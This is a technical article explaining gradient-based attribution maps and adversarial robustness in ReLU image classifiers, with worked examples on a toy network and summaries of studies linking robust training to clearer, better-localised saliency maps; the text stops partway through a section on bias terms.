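# Gradient-based attribution and adversarial robustness in ReLU classifiers

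## The gradient of a ReLU classifier and what an adversarial example is

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network. For an image classifier, they compute how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel and use the results to give each pixel a score. The resulting array is an attribution map, which people usually view as a picture beside the original image. Adversarial robustness concerns how far an input has to move before the classifier's label changes, when an attacker picks the direction.

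Gradient-based attribution and adversarial robustness both involve the gradient of a network's output with respect to its input. They are also linked by the empirical finding that networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations have attribution maps that look clearer to people. Much of the theory behind that finding concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), because the gradient of such a network has a simple form that allows exact statements.

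### Scores, activation patterns and linear regions

A classifier for K classes computes a score fₖ(x) for each class k from an input x and returns the class with the highest score. A final softmax step usually converts the scores into probabilities, but it preserves their order and so doesn't change the label. The decision boundary consists of the inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. When there are only two classes, the sign of the difference f between their scores determines the label.

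The scores come from a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of offsets (biases). Every layer except the last then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result. In a ReLU network this function is ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry belongs to one unit, or neuron. For a given input, a unit is on if the number passed to ReLU is positive and off otherwise. The input's activation pattern is the list of these states for all units in the network.

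Hold the pattern fixed and the network has no nonlinearity left. With two hidden layers the scores become

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Multiplying out gives f(x) = Vx + a, an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, give the general formula for V and a, and point out that one pass of the input through the network is enough to compute them.

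The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, called a linear region, because each unit contributes one linear inequality (its argument is positive, or it is not). The regions tile the whole input space and are the same for all K class scores. Inside a region, the gradient of fₖ is the k-th row of V, which is the same at every point. At a border between two regions, a unit switches state. The scores stay continuous there because the unit's argument is zero, but their gradients generally jump. Etmann (2019) concludes in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* that the derivative of a ReLU network is constant almost everywhere and discontinuous in between.

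The number of regions can grow exponentially with the depth of the network, according to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023). How the regions fit together is less well understood, but *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves two bounds for fully connected ReLU networks with d inputs, excluding a negligible set of degenerate weights. A region has at most 2d neighbours on average, whatever the network's width and depth, and at least d neighbours if the first layer has d or more units. For a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit, d is 784, so if the first layer has at least 784 units, a region has between 784 and 1,568 neighbours on average, each with its own affine map.

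A network with two inputs and one ReLU is small enough to work through by hand. Call it the example network:

f(x1, x2) = 1 + 0.1·x1 − 4·ReLU(x2 − 0.5),

with the class given by the sign of f. Its single unit makes two regions, which meet along the line x2 = 0.5. Below the line the unit is off, f equals 1 + 0.1·x1 and the gradient is (0.1, 0). Above the line f equals 3 + 0.1·x1 − 4·x2 and the gradient is (0.1, −4). Both formulas give 1 + 0.1·x1 on the line itself, so the score does not jump, while the second entry of the gradient drops from 0 to −4. The input (1, 0) lies in the lower region. Its score is 1.1 and its class is positive.

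### Four maps from one gradient

The attribution maps discussed here all use this gradient, but they differ in where they evaluate it and what they multiply it by. In the table, x′ is a reference input called the baseline, and z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

| Map | Score of feature i | Value for the example network at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ | (0.1, 0) |
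| Gradient × input | xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ | (0.1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα | (1.1, 0) with x′ = (−10, 0); (0, 1.1) with x′ = (1, 0.775) |
| SmoothGrad | average of ∂f(x + z)/∂xᵢ over the noise z | (0.1, −0.63) with σ = 0.5 |

The saliency map is the plain gradient of a class score, though some authors plot its absolute values. Gradient × input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the feature's value, by analogy with a linear model, where each feature adds its weight times its value to the total. Inside a linear region, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + a, where a is the region's offset, so the products add up to f(x) − a. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) state that the products add up to the full change in score from the all-zero input only when f is linear. But this also holds for ReLU networks without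 biases, since their offset is zero in every region.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposes integrated gradients because the plain gradient can miss a feature that changed the output. Its example is the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x could have caused the rise. But the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the saliency map gives x no credit. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a chosen baseline x′ to the input x. With a baseline of 0, x gets a score of 1, the whole change in output. In general, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property the paper calls completeness.

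Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the features, which depends a good deal on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image for an object recogniser. In the example network, both (−10, 0) and (1, 0.775) have a score of exactly zero. The path from (−10, 0) stays in the lower region and gives all the attribution to the first feature, while the path from (1, 0.775) gives it all to the second. The all-zero baseline, which has a score of 1, gives attributions of (0.1, 0), the same as the saliency map.

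SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which smooths its jumps between regions. The signed average is the exact gradient of another model, whose output is the original score averaged over the noise. Sarpong and Commey point out that the version with absolute values has no such interpretation. In the example, when σ is 0.5, the noise pushes the second feature above 0.5 with probability 0.16. Multiplying this probability by −4 gives the −0.63 in the table.

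For a ReLU network, all these methods therefore use a finite set of vectors, the gradients of the network's linear regions. The saliency map takes the gradient of one region. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) observe in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that integrated gradients weights the gradient of each region along a straight path by the length of the path inside that region. SmoothGrad weights the gradients of the regions around the input by each region's probability under the noise. In practice, both methods approximate these averages by sampling. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, still compare against both, using 200 points on the path from a black image for integrated gradients and 50 noisy copies of the input for SmoothGrad.

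### Adversarial perturbations and the robustness radius

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, designed to change the label a classifier assigns. The changed input is an adversarial example. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested a standard ResNet-50, a convolutional ReLU network, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand categories. The network classified 76.35% of them correctly. When AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, could change every colour value by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255, accuracy fell to 0.00%.

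Random noise of a similar size has far less effect. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) note in their review of the field, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, that only noise of very large variance fools most networks. The decision boundary is far from the input in most directions but very close in a few.

The distance in the worst direction is the robustness radius:

ρ(x) = the smallest ‖r‖ for which x + r has a different label from x.

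The value depends on how one measures length. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature (the measure in the ImageNet test above), and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of all the absolute changes. For a classifier whose score is affine everywhere, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, the radius has a closed form:

ρ(x) = |f(x)| / (dual norm of w).

The dual norm measures how much a linear function can change over a ball of radius 1. If every feature can move by up to 1, an attacker changes the score most by moving them all by 1 in the direction of their weights' signs, or all against it. This changes the score by the sum of the |wᵢ|, so ℓ1 is dual to ℓ∞. Similarly, ℓ∞ is dual to ℓ1 and ℓ2 is dual to itself.

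A ReLU network is affine only inside each linear region, so Croce and colleagues use the formula to compute two distances. The first, d_B, is the distance from the input to the nearest border of its linear region. The second, d_D, is the linearised robustness, which is the distance from the input to where the decision boundary would be if the affine map at the input held everywhere. If d_D is no larger than d_B, the nearest point on that boundary lies in the region where the affine map holds, and d_D is the exact robustness radius. If d_B is smaller, one can conclude only that the radius is at least d_B.

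The example network at (1, 0) falls under the unfavourable case. The border x2 = 0.5 is 0.5 away. Below it the score is 1 + 0.1·x1, which reaches zero only at x1 = −10, so the linearised robustness is 1.1/0.1 = 11. The real boundary is much closer. Above the border the score is 3 + 0.1·x1 − 4·x2, and extending that formula down to (1, 0) gives 3.1. The length of (0.1, −4) is about 4.001, so the ℓ2 distance to the zero line is 3.1/4.001, or about 0.775. The nearest point on that line is about (0.98, 0.77), which lies above x2 = 0.5, so the robustness radius is 0.775. Reaching it changes the first feature by 0.02 and the second by 0.77.

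The saliency map at this input is (0.1, 0). It gives the second feature a score of zero, although changing that feature flips the label with by far the smallest perturbation, and it overstates the distance to the boundary by a factor of 14. The gradient is correct, but it describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the input, while the label depends on the function's behaviour farther away. A local gradient can therefore miss the feature that decides the label. At (1, 0.7), on the other side of the border, the gradient is (0.1, −4), so the second feature gets the larger score. The linearised robustness there is 0.075, and this value is exact because the border is farther away, at 0.2.

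Croce and colleagues show, in plots of small networks with one hidden layer, that ordinary training produces linear regions too small for meaningful guarantees, so it is not unusual for an input's nearest boundary to lie outside its own region, as in the example network. Wang and colleagues point out that attacks that recompute the gradient after every step usually beat the single-step attack, and they take this as a sign that the gradient at the input often belongs to the wrong piece of boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, however, report that the smallest ℓ2 perturbation and the gradient of the loss at the input are closely aligned in most networks. These findings are compatible because a path to the boundary may cross many regions and still have much the same gradient in each. In the example network, the gradients on the two sides of the border are nearly perpendicular, which is close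 to the worst case. How reliable a saliency map is as a guide to the label depends on how much the gradient turns between the input and the boundary.

Croce and colleagues cite a proof that finding the exact radius is NP-hard for ReLU networks, which means that no efficient method is known for all cases. According to an appendix to *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026), the difficulty comes from how the flat pieces of the boundary fit together. Within a single region, the boundary is flat and the nearest point on its flat extension is unique, so the difficulty does not arise there.

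### Training against perturbations

Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average loss L(x, y; θ), a number that is large when the scores favour a class other than the true label y. Adversarial training replaces the loss at each example by the worst loss nearby:

minimise over θ the average of max L(x + r, y; θ), the maximum being over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

In practice the inner maximum can't be computed exactly, so training approximates it with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes a few gradient steps that increase the loss and projects the result back into the ball of radius ε. Training then updates the weights on the perturbed example.

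With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−f)) for a positive example, the example network has a loss of 0.29 at (1, 0). The worst point within an ℓ2 distance of 1 has a score of −0.90 and a loss of 1.24, so exact adversarial training with ε = 1 would push the weight of −4 strongly toward zero. A gradient attack that starts at (1, 0) would miss that point. The second entry of the gradient is zero everywhere on the line x2 = 0, so the attack never leaves the line, where the lowest score within the ball is 1.0. Starting from a random point with x2 above 0.5 avoids this problem. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a lower bound such as d_B.

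Adversarial training improves robustness, but it can lower accuracy on unmodified images and slow training. In the ImageNet test by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 34.96% accuracy under the attack that reduced the standard model's accuracy to zero, but its accuracy on unmodified images was 63.99% instead of 76.35%. For a larger model, a Swin Transformer, each training step with a three-step attack took 3.9 times as long as an ordinary step. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues warn that the protection does not necessarily carry over to perturbations measured in another norm.

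A cheaper idea is to penalise the gradient directly. The training objective becomes

L(x, y; θ) + λ·‖∇ₓL(x, y; θ)‖²,

where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Etmann traces this gradient penalty to Drucker and Le Cun, who introduced it in 1992 under the name double backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for derivatives of a network, and here it has to run through its own output, because updating the weights requires the derivative of a derivative. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) restates the penalty for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification.

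The gradient penalty is a first-order approximation to adversarial training. A small perturbation r changes the loss by about ⟨∇ₓL, r⟩, and the maximum of this over the ball of radius ε is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore use the unsquared ℓ1 norm to defend against ℓ∞ attacks. The penalty has the same weakness as the linear approximation it relies on. At (1, 0) the loss gradient of the example network is (−0.025, 0), with a squared length of 0.0006. The penalty at that input is almost zero and does not lead training to change the weight that puts the boundary 0.775 away.

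On real networks, how well the gradient penalty works depends strongly on the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer, which uses a smooth activation, with the penalty alone and reached 51.58% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training reached 56.12%, but the penalty took only about 63% as long per step. They also trained three versions of ResNet-50 with the penalty. The versions with GELU and SiLU, smooth activations that resemble a ReLU with a rounded corner, reached 30.00% and 30.58% under attack. The ReLU version reached only 6.82%, and its accuracy on clean images fell to 16.94%. Adversarial training of the same three networks gave between 31.60% and 33.40% under attack, so a ReLU network can become robust, but the penalty failed to make it so.

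Their explanation is that the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable, so gradient descent on a penalty built from it is not guaranteed to work. Etmann had studied the same jumps in the gradient five years earlier and judged them a minor problem, because averaging over a batch of examples smooths them out. He tested this on a network with 13 hidden units fitted to a sine curve. The ImageNet comparison is stronger evidence than this test, at least for penalties strong enough to compete with adversarial training.

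### Which networks the theory covers

The description by linear regions is exact for any network whose operations are all piecewise affine. Such operations include ReLU, leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero), max pooling (which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values), convolutions and residual connections. Many recent vision models are not piecewise affine. Vision transformers commonly use smooth activations, and their attention layers multiply functions of the input together, so their gradients vary continuously and they have no linear regions in the strict sense. The statements about ReLU networks hold only approximately for these models. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because ReLU networks themselves look approximately smooth at scales larger than their linear regions, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues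 remark.

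## What counts as a better attribution map, and what robust training changes

Papers on robust networks call their attribution maps sharper, cleaner, less noisy, more human-aligned or more interpretable. Some use these words for maps in which their authors can make out the object. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) uses "explainable" for networks whose maps score high on four automatic metrics. These terms cover at least five properties, and a map can have one without the others.

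### Five properties and their measures

| Property | Meaning | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | A few features carry most of the total score | Gini index, Hoyer index, share of features above a threshold |
| Perceptual similarity | The map looks like the object in the image | Human judgement, agreement with regions that people mark, similarity to a generative model's gradient |
| Localisation | High scores fall on the object | Share of attribution inside a bounding box or mask, position of the top pixel |
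| Faithfulness | High scores fall on features the output depends on | Accuracy or class score after removing or keeping the top-ranked pixels |
| Stability | A small change to the input changes the map little | Local Lipschitz constant, top-k overlap, rank correlation |

For a map a with d features, the Hoyer index is

(√d − ‖a‖₁/‖a‖₂) / (√d − 1).

It is 0 if all features have the same absolute score and 1 if a single feature has all of it. The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, sorts the absolute scores from smallest to largest and computes

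1 − 2·Σₖ (|a₍ₖ₎|/‖a‖₁)·(d − k + ½)/d.

The Gini index runs from 0 for equal scores to 1 − 1/d for a single non-zero score. Shuffling the pixels does not change a map's sparsity, so sparsity does not measure where the scores lie. A simpler measure is the share of features that score above some fraction of the maximum, but one extreme pixel can make any map look sparse by this measure.

Perceptual similarity is harder to measure. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that researchers have used the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for three different findings. The first is that robust networks have gradients that highlight the relevant parts of an image. The second is that following such a gradient step by step can turn the image into a recognisable member of another class. The third is that SmoothGrad maps look sharper than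 plain gradients. The second finding concerns generated images, so it is only indirect evidence about attribution maps. Instead of judging similarity by eye, Srinivas and colleagues compare a classifier's gradient with that of a diffusion model, a generative model whose gradient points towards more probable images.

Measuring localisation requires a person to mark the object first. One measure is the share of the attribution that falls inside the marked area. In the Pointing Game, a map succeeds if its highest-scoring pixel is inside that area. Weakly supervised localisation (WSL) draws a box around only the high-scoring pixels. The map succeeds if the overlap between this box and the person's box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover.

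Faithfulness tests measure how the output changes when features are removed. Deletion sets the top-ranked pixels to zero in steps and measures the area under the curve of the class probability, where a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. The results depend on the value that replaces a removed feature. In the example network at (1, 0), the saliency map is (0.1, 0). Replacing the second feature with 0 changes nothing, so the map looks faithful, but replacing it with 1 lowers the score from 1.1 to −0.9, which makes the same map look unfaithful.

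The local Lipschitz constant of a map A at x is the maximum of

‖A(x′) − A(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

over all x′ within some distance r of x. For the saliency map of a ReLU network this number behaves oddly, because the gradient is constant inside a linear region and jumps at the border. At (1, 0) in the example network it is 0 for any r up to 0.5. For any larger r it is 8, since the map changes by 4 over a distance of 0.5. If x may also vary, two points on either side of the border can be as close as one likes and the ratio has no upper limit. Measures based on ranks avoid this problem. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two maps have in common. Between (1, 0) and (1, 0.7) the top-1 overlap is zero, because the first feature ranks highest at one point and the second at the other.

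### Maps that have one property and lack another

A map that scores each pixel by the absolute difference in brightness from its right-hand neighbour is a crude edge detector. It is sparse wherever the image has large flat areas, and it looks like a drawing of the object. On a plain background, all its high scores lie on the object. It is also stable, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 for every image. But the computation never uses the classifier, so replacing all the classifier's weights with random numbers would leave the map unchanged. If the classifier happened to rely on outlines, deleting the edge pixels could still lower the class probability, and the map would pass a faithfulness test by luck. Srinivas and colleagues cite earlier work showing that judging maps by visual quality has, in practice, produced striking methods whose output does not depend on the model.

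A map can score well on localisation without using the image at all. Nourelahi and colleagues cite a result that a fixed Gaussian bump reaches about 52% on weakly supervised localisation in ImageNet. The bump is presumably at the centre, where photographers tend to place the subject. Because of this result, they dropped images whose object fills more than half the frame.

A faithful map can also score poorly on localisation. If a classifier recognises ships by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water, and its low score is due to the classifier's reliance on water rather than a fault in the map. Sparse maps can miss the object too, in which case making them sparser would not improve them. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) describes the saliency maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 as sparse and uninformative,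 with the most critical pixels often outside the subject.

### The effect as people first saw it

The paper usually cited for this effect is *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018). They trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and a part of ImageNet regrouped into a few broad animal classes. Each network had a standard version and versions trained against PGD attacks. The ℓ∞ attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST, 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on ImageNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

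They then plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features of the object, while the standard networks' gradients looked like noise. The comparison was made by eye and is evidence only about perceptual similarity, and the authors call their experiments exploratory. They reason that people ignore perturbations this small, so a network trained to ignore them has to rely on features more like the ones people use.

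About six months earlier, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* had reported smoother and more intuitive gradients in networks trained with a gradient penalty on digits, house numbers and letters. Adversarial training with a single-step attack helped only slightly in that comparison. These gradients were again judged by eye. The 11 people in the paper's human study rated adversarial examples, not attribution maps. On the digits, they identified 16.4% of the examples made against the penalised network as the attacker's target class, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary network.

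Tsipras and colleagues also analyse an artificial task that shows why a better-looking map is hard to interpret. One feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. Another d features are Gaussian with variance 1, each with a mean shifted slightly towards the label, by η. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a linear classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.06 away from the label reduces this to below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

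The saliency map of a linear classifier is its vector of weights. The averaging classifier therefore has a map spread evenly over 10,000 features, with a Hoyer index near 0, and the robust classifier has a map with a single non-zero entry and an index of 1. Both maps are completely faithful. The robust classifier's map is sparser because that classifier uses less of the input. So when two networks have different maps, the networks may compute different things, or one map may describe its network better than the other does. Comparing the maps alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

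### Other routes to robustness

The effect does not require adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, studied randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over Gaussian noise. They used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet images but never on adversarial ones. Starting from a photograph, they took 300 gradient steps to raise the averaged score of a chosen class, estimating each gradient from 20 noisy copies. They limited the total change to an ℓ2 length of 40, which is about a tenth of the brightness range per value if spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image.

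The resulting images looked like the chosen class, as they did for an adversarially trained network, while an ordinary network produced a grainy version of the original photograph. With σ = 1 the procedure tended to produce one coherent object, and with σ = 0.25 it scattered parts of the object over the image. Kaur and colleagues did not score attribution maps on any of the five properties. They judged the images produced by following the gradient, again by eye.

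A third approach limits how fast the output can change anywhere. A network is 1-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance never changes the output by more than that distance. In *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) constrained the weight matrices to enforce this limit and found clearer gradients on MNIST without adversarial training. They too compared the gradient images by eye.

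Serrurier and colleagues measured faithfulness in this kind of network. Their networks combine the constraint with a loss from optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. They replace ReLU with an activation that sorts values in pairs, which is still piecewise linear. Faithfulness was measured as the correlation between the summed attribution scores of a set of pixels and the drop in the class score when noise replaced those pixels. On ImageNet, the correlation for the saliency map was 0.240 for their network and 0.004 for an ordinary ResNet-50. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the gap was small, 0.091 against 0.080.

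On ImageNet, the stability score was 0.60, compared with 0.74. This score is one minus the rank correlation between the maps of nearby inputs, so lower is better. The saliency maps also matched the regions that people had marked as important better than the maps of more than 100 other networks did, but accuracy fell from 75% to 67%.

These results cover faithfulness, stability and perceptual similarity, but one faithfulness result should be treated with caution. SmoothGrad on the same constrained ImageNet network had a correlation of 0.001. Serrurier and colleagues describe the two maps as nearly identical for their networks, so either the maps differ more than that or the faithfulness score is very sensitive to small differences. The experiment also changes the constraint, the loss and the activation together, so we cannot tell how much the constraint contributes.

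### Twelve networks and nine attribution methods

Nourelahi and colleagues tested whether the effect holds for attribution methods other than the plain gradient. They used standard and adversarially trained versions of five convolutional architectures (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2), plus two ResNet-50 networks trained with AdvProp, which mixes ordinary and adversarial images. For each network, they computed maps with up to nine methods on 2,000 ImageNet images that both versions of the architecture classified correctly.

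Three of the methods use the input gradient: the gradient itself, integrated gradients and a gradient-based approximation of SHAP. Two, CAM and GradCAM, weight the channels of the last convolutional layer. The other four hide or blur parts of the image and record the change in output.

Robust networks had significantly better localisation than standard ones with the gradient-based methods (p < 0.003), but there was no significant difference with the other methods. On a second set of 2,000 images, some of which the networks misclassified, standard networks did better with the methods that hide or blur parts of the image. Adversarial training thus improves only the maps that follow the gradient back to the pixels. CAM and GradCAM stop at a late layer, which may be why their maps contain little noise for robust training to remove.

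The table gives the scores of the four ResNet-50 networks, averaged over eight methods.

| Training images | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Pointing Game | WSL | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.15% | 0.89 | 80.13% | 46.11% | 0.727 | 0.108 |
| Mixed, one-step attack | 77.31% | 0.91 | 83.34% | 50.11% | 0.778 | 0.112 |
| Mixed, five-step attack | 77.01% | 0.90 | 78.54% | 48.07% | 0.796 | 0.121 |
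| Adversarial only | 56.25% | 0.56 | 84.63% | 53.27% | 0.496 | 0.057 |

Architecture matters about as much as adversarial training for the WSL average. Adversarial training raised the average by about 7 points for ResNet-50 and 6 for DenseNet-161. It raised GoogLeNet's by under 2 points, barely changed MobileNet-v2's, and lowered AlexNet's by 2 points.

For every group of methods, robust networks did better than standard ones on Deletion and worse on Insertion, the two faithfulness scores. Nourelahi and colleagues explain this by differences in the networks' confidence. Both scores are areas under a curve of class probability, and a network that gives the whole image a probability of 0.56 has a lower curve than one that gives it 0.89, whatever the map. They found a rank correlation of 0.88 across networks between mean confidence and mean Deletion score, and they advise against using either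 score to compare networks with different confidence. Their study is therefore sound evidence on localisation, but it doesn't settle whether robust training makes maps more faithful. It did not measure sparsity or stability.

A smaller study, *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability* (Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues, 2024), supports the localisation result using hand-drawn masks. Santos and colleagues outlined the object in 1,200 photographs and divided the mean attribution score inside the outline by the mean score outside. Adversarial training raised this ratio for five of six attribution methods, mainly because the background scores fell. The five included GradCAM, which did not improve in the larger comparison. Santos and colleagues also cite a conflicting report by Moayeri and colleagues that adversarially trained networks are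 more sensitive to the background than standard ones. They object that the report gives no uncertainty estimates.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

The largest measured gain comes from CLIP, which is not a ReLU network. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a matching caption into similar vectors. A saliency map for CLIP is the gradient of the similarity between the image and a text prompt. In *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained the image encoder for two more passes over ImageNet, without labels or captions. During this training, a ten-step attack perturbed each pixel by up to 4/255, and the encoder learned to give the perturbed image the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean one.

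Localisation was tested with a vision transformer on 12,419 images with object masks. The highest-scoring pixel of the saliency map fell on the object in 71.15% of images, up from 25.77% with the original model, and the share of attribution inside the mask rose from 31.32% to 53.98%. Methods that did worse on the original model gained more. On the highest-scoring-pixel test, GradCAM improved from 51.00% to 73.98%, while Grad-ECLIP, a method designed for CLIP, rose only from 86.61% to 87.40%.

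The overlap between the thresholded saliency map and the object's mask rose from 2.16% to 4.31% with fine-tuning, but stayed very low. A map that marks a few pixels on an object can do well on the top-pixel test and still cover almost none of the object, so sparsity conflicts with this form of localisation. Gong and colleagues designed their training to make gradients sparse, but their main comparisons measure localisation and faithfulness, the latter by removing pixels and retraining.

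The fine-tuning also reduced accuracy, mostly on datasets other than ImageNet. In a larger version of CLIP, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.90% to 70.88%, while the average over other datasets fell from 72.95% to 60.99%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it fell from 62.65% to 18.56%. After fine-tuning with perturbations of only 1/255, the average over the other datasets was 70.11%, and the maps reportedly still improved substantially.

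### Training for the map instead of for robustness

If robustness and clear gradients have a common cause, training for clear gradients might also produce robustness. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. They computed saliency maps from an adversarially trained network and trained a new network to have small gradients that point in the same direction as those maps. The new network was more robust than one trained only to have small gradients, so the direction of the gradients mattered as well as their size. SmoothGrad maps worked better as targets than plain gradients, especially against large perturbations and attacks in a different norm. Noack and colleagues take this as a sign that the method does more than copy the robust network, though all their targets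 came from a robust network.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, likewise trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients and found significant robustness on several datasets and architectures. Classifiers with better-aligned gradients were more robust, and adding the alignment objective to existing adversarial training methods improved those methods.

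## Alignment between the gradient and the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed a geometric reason for the clearer gradients of robust networks. When the decision boundary moves away from an image, they argue, the saliency map turns towards the image. To measure this, they defined the alignment of a classifier at an input x:

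α(x) = |⟨x, g⟩| / ‖g‖,

where g is the gradient of the predicted class's score. All lengths here are ℓ2. Alignment equals ‖x‖·|cos δ|, where δ is the angle between the image and the saliency map, both treated as long vectors. It is 0 if the two are perpendicular and reaches its maximum, ‖x‖, if one is a multiple of the other. It also has a simple relation to the gradient × input map, whose scores add up to ⟨x, g⟩.

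### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ whose label is the sign of f(x), the alignment α(x) equals the robustness radius. The radius is |f(x)|/‖w‖ = |⟨w, x⟩|/‖w‖, which is α(x) because w is the gradient of f.

The equality generally fails when the classifier has an offset. If f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, the robustness radius is |⟨w, x⟩ + b|/‖w‖, which is at most α(x) + |b|/‖w‖. Such a classifier can be robust because its weights resemble the image or because its offset is large.

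### ReLU networks without biases

The argument requires only positive homogeneity, which is a weaker condition than linearity. A function f is positively homogeneous if f(ax) = a·f(x) for every a > 0. A ReLU network without biases has this property because multiplying the input by a multiplies every unit's pre-activation by a, so no unit changes state and the output is also multiplied by a.

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions then gives the score in terms of the gradient. Differentiating f(ax) = a·f(x) with respect to a, and setting a = 1, gives

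⟨x, ∇f(x)⟩ = f(x).

The textbook theorem assumes a continuous gradient, but it also holds for ReLU networks, whose gradients are not continuous, at any x inside a linear region. This is because the proof uses only the ray from the origin through x, and the whole ray lies in that region. If f is the difference between two class scores, dividing both sides of the theorem's equation by ‖∇f(x)‖ shows that the linearised robustness equals the alignment computed from f.

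Networks without biases are usable in practice. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, removed the biases from standard architectures and found that accuracy fell surprisingly little in two application domains. They did it for a different reason, which was to compute attributions faster. In such a network, gradient × input equals integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline, because the gradient is constant along the path from the baseline to the input. One gradient therefore replaces the 20 to 300 usually needed to approximate the integral.

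The equality holds only for linearised robustness. The function f(x1, x2) = x1 − 4·ReLU(x2 − 0.5·x1) is a version of the example network with no biases. At (1, 0) its gradient is (1, 0), so alignment and linearised robustness are both 1. Above the line x2 = 0.5·x1, however, the score is 3·x1 − 4·x2, which is zero at (0.64, 0.48), a distance of 0.6 from the input.

### The bias term

Most networks have biases, and Etmann and colleagues extend the result to them by scaling the biases along with the input. If both grow by a factor a, the output does too, so Euler's theorem applies to the input and the biases together:

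f(x) = ⟨x, ∇ₓf(x)⟩ + β(x), with β(x) = Σₖ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ.

The sum runs over all biases in the network, including the running means that batch normalisation subtracts. The bias term β is constant inside a linear region and equals the region's offset. The decomposition covers convolutions, skip connections and pooling, so it applies to a standard ResNet.

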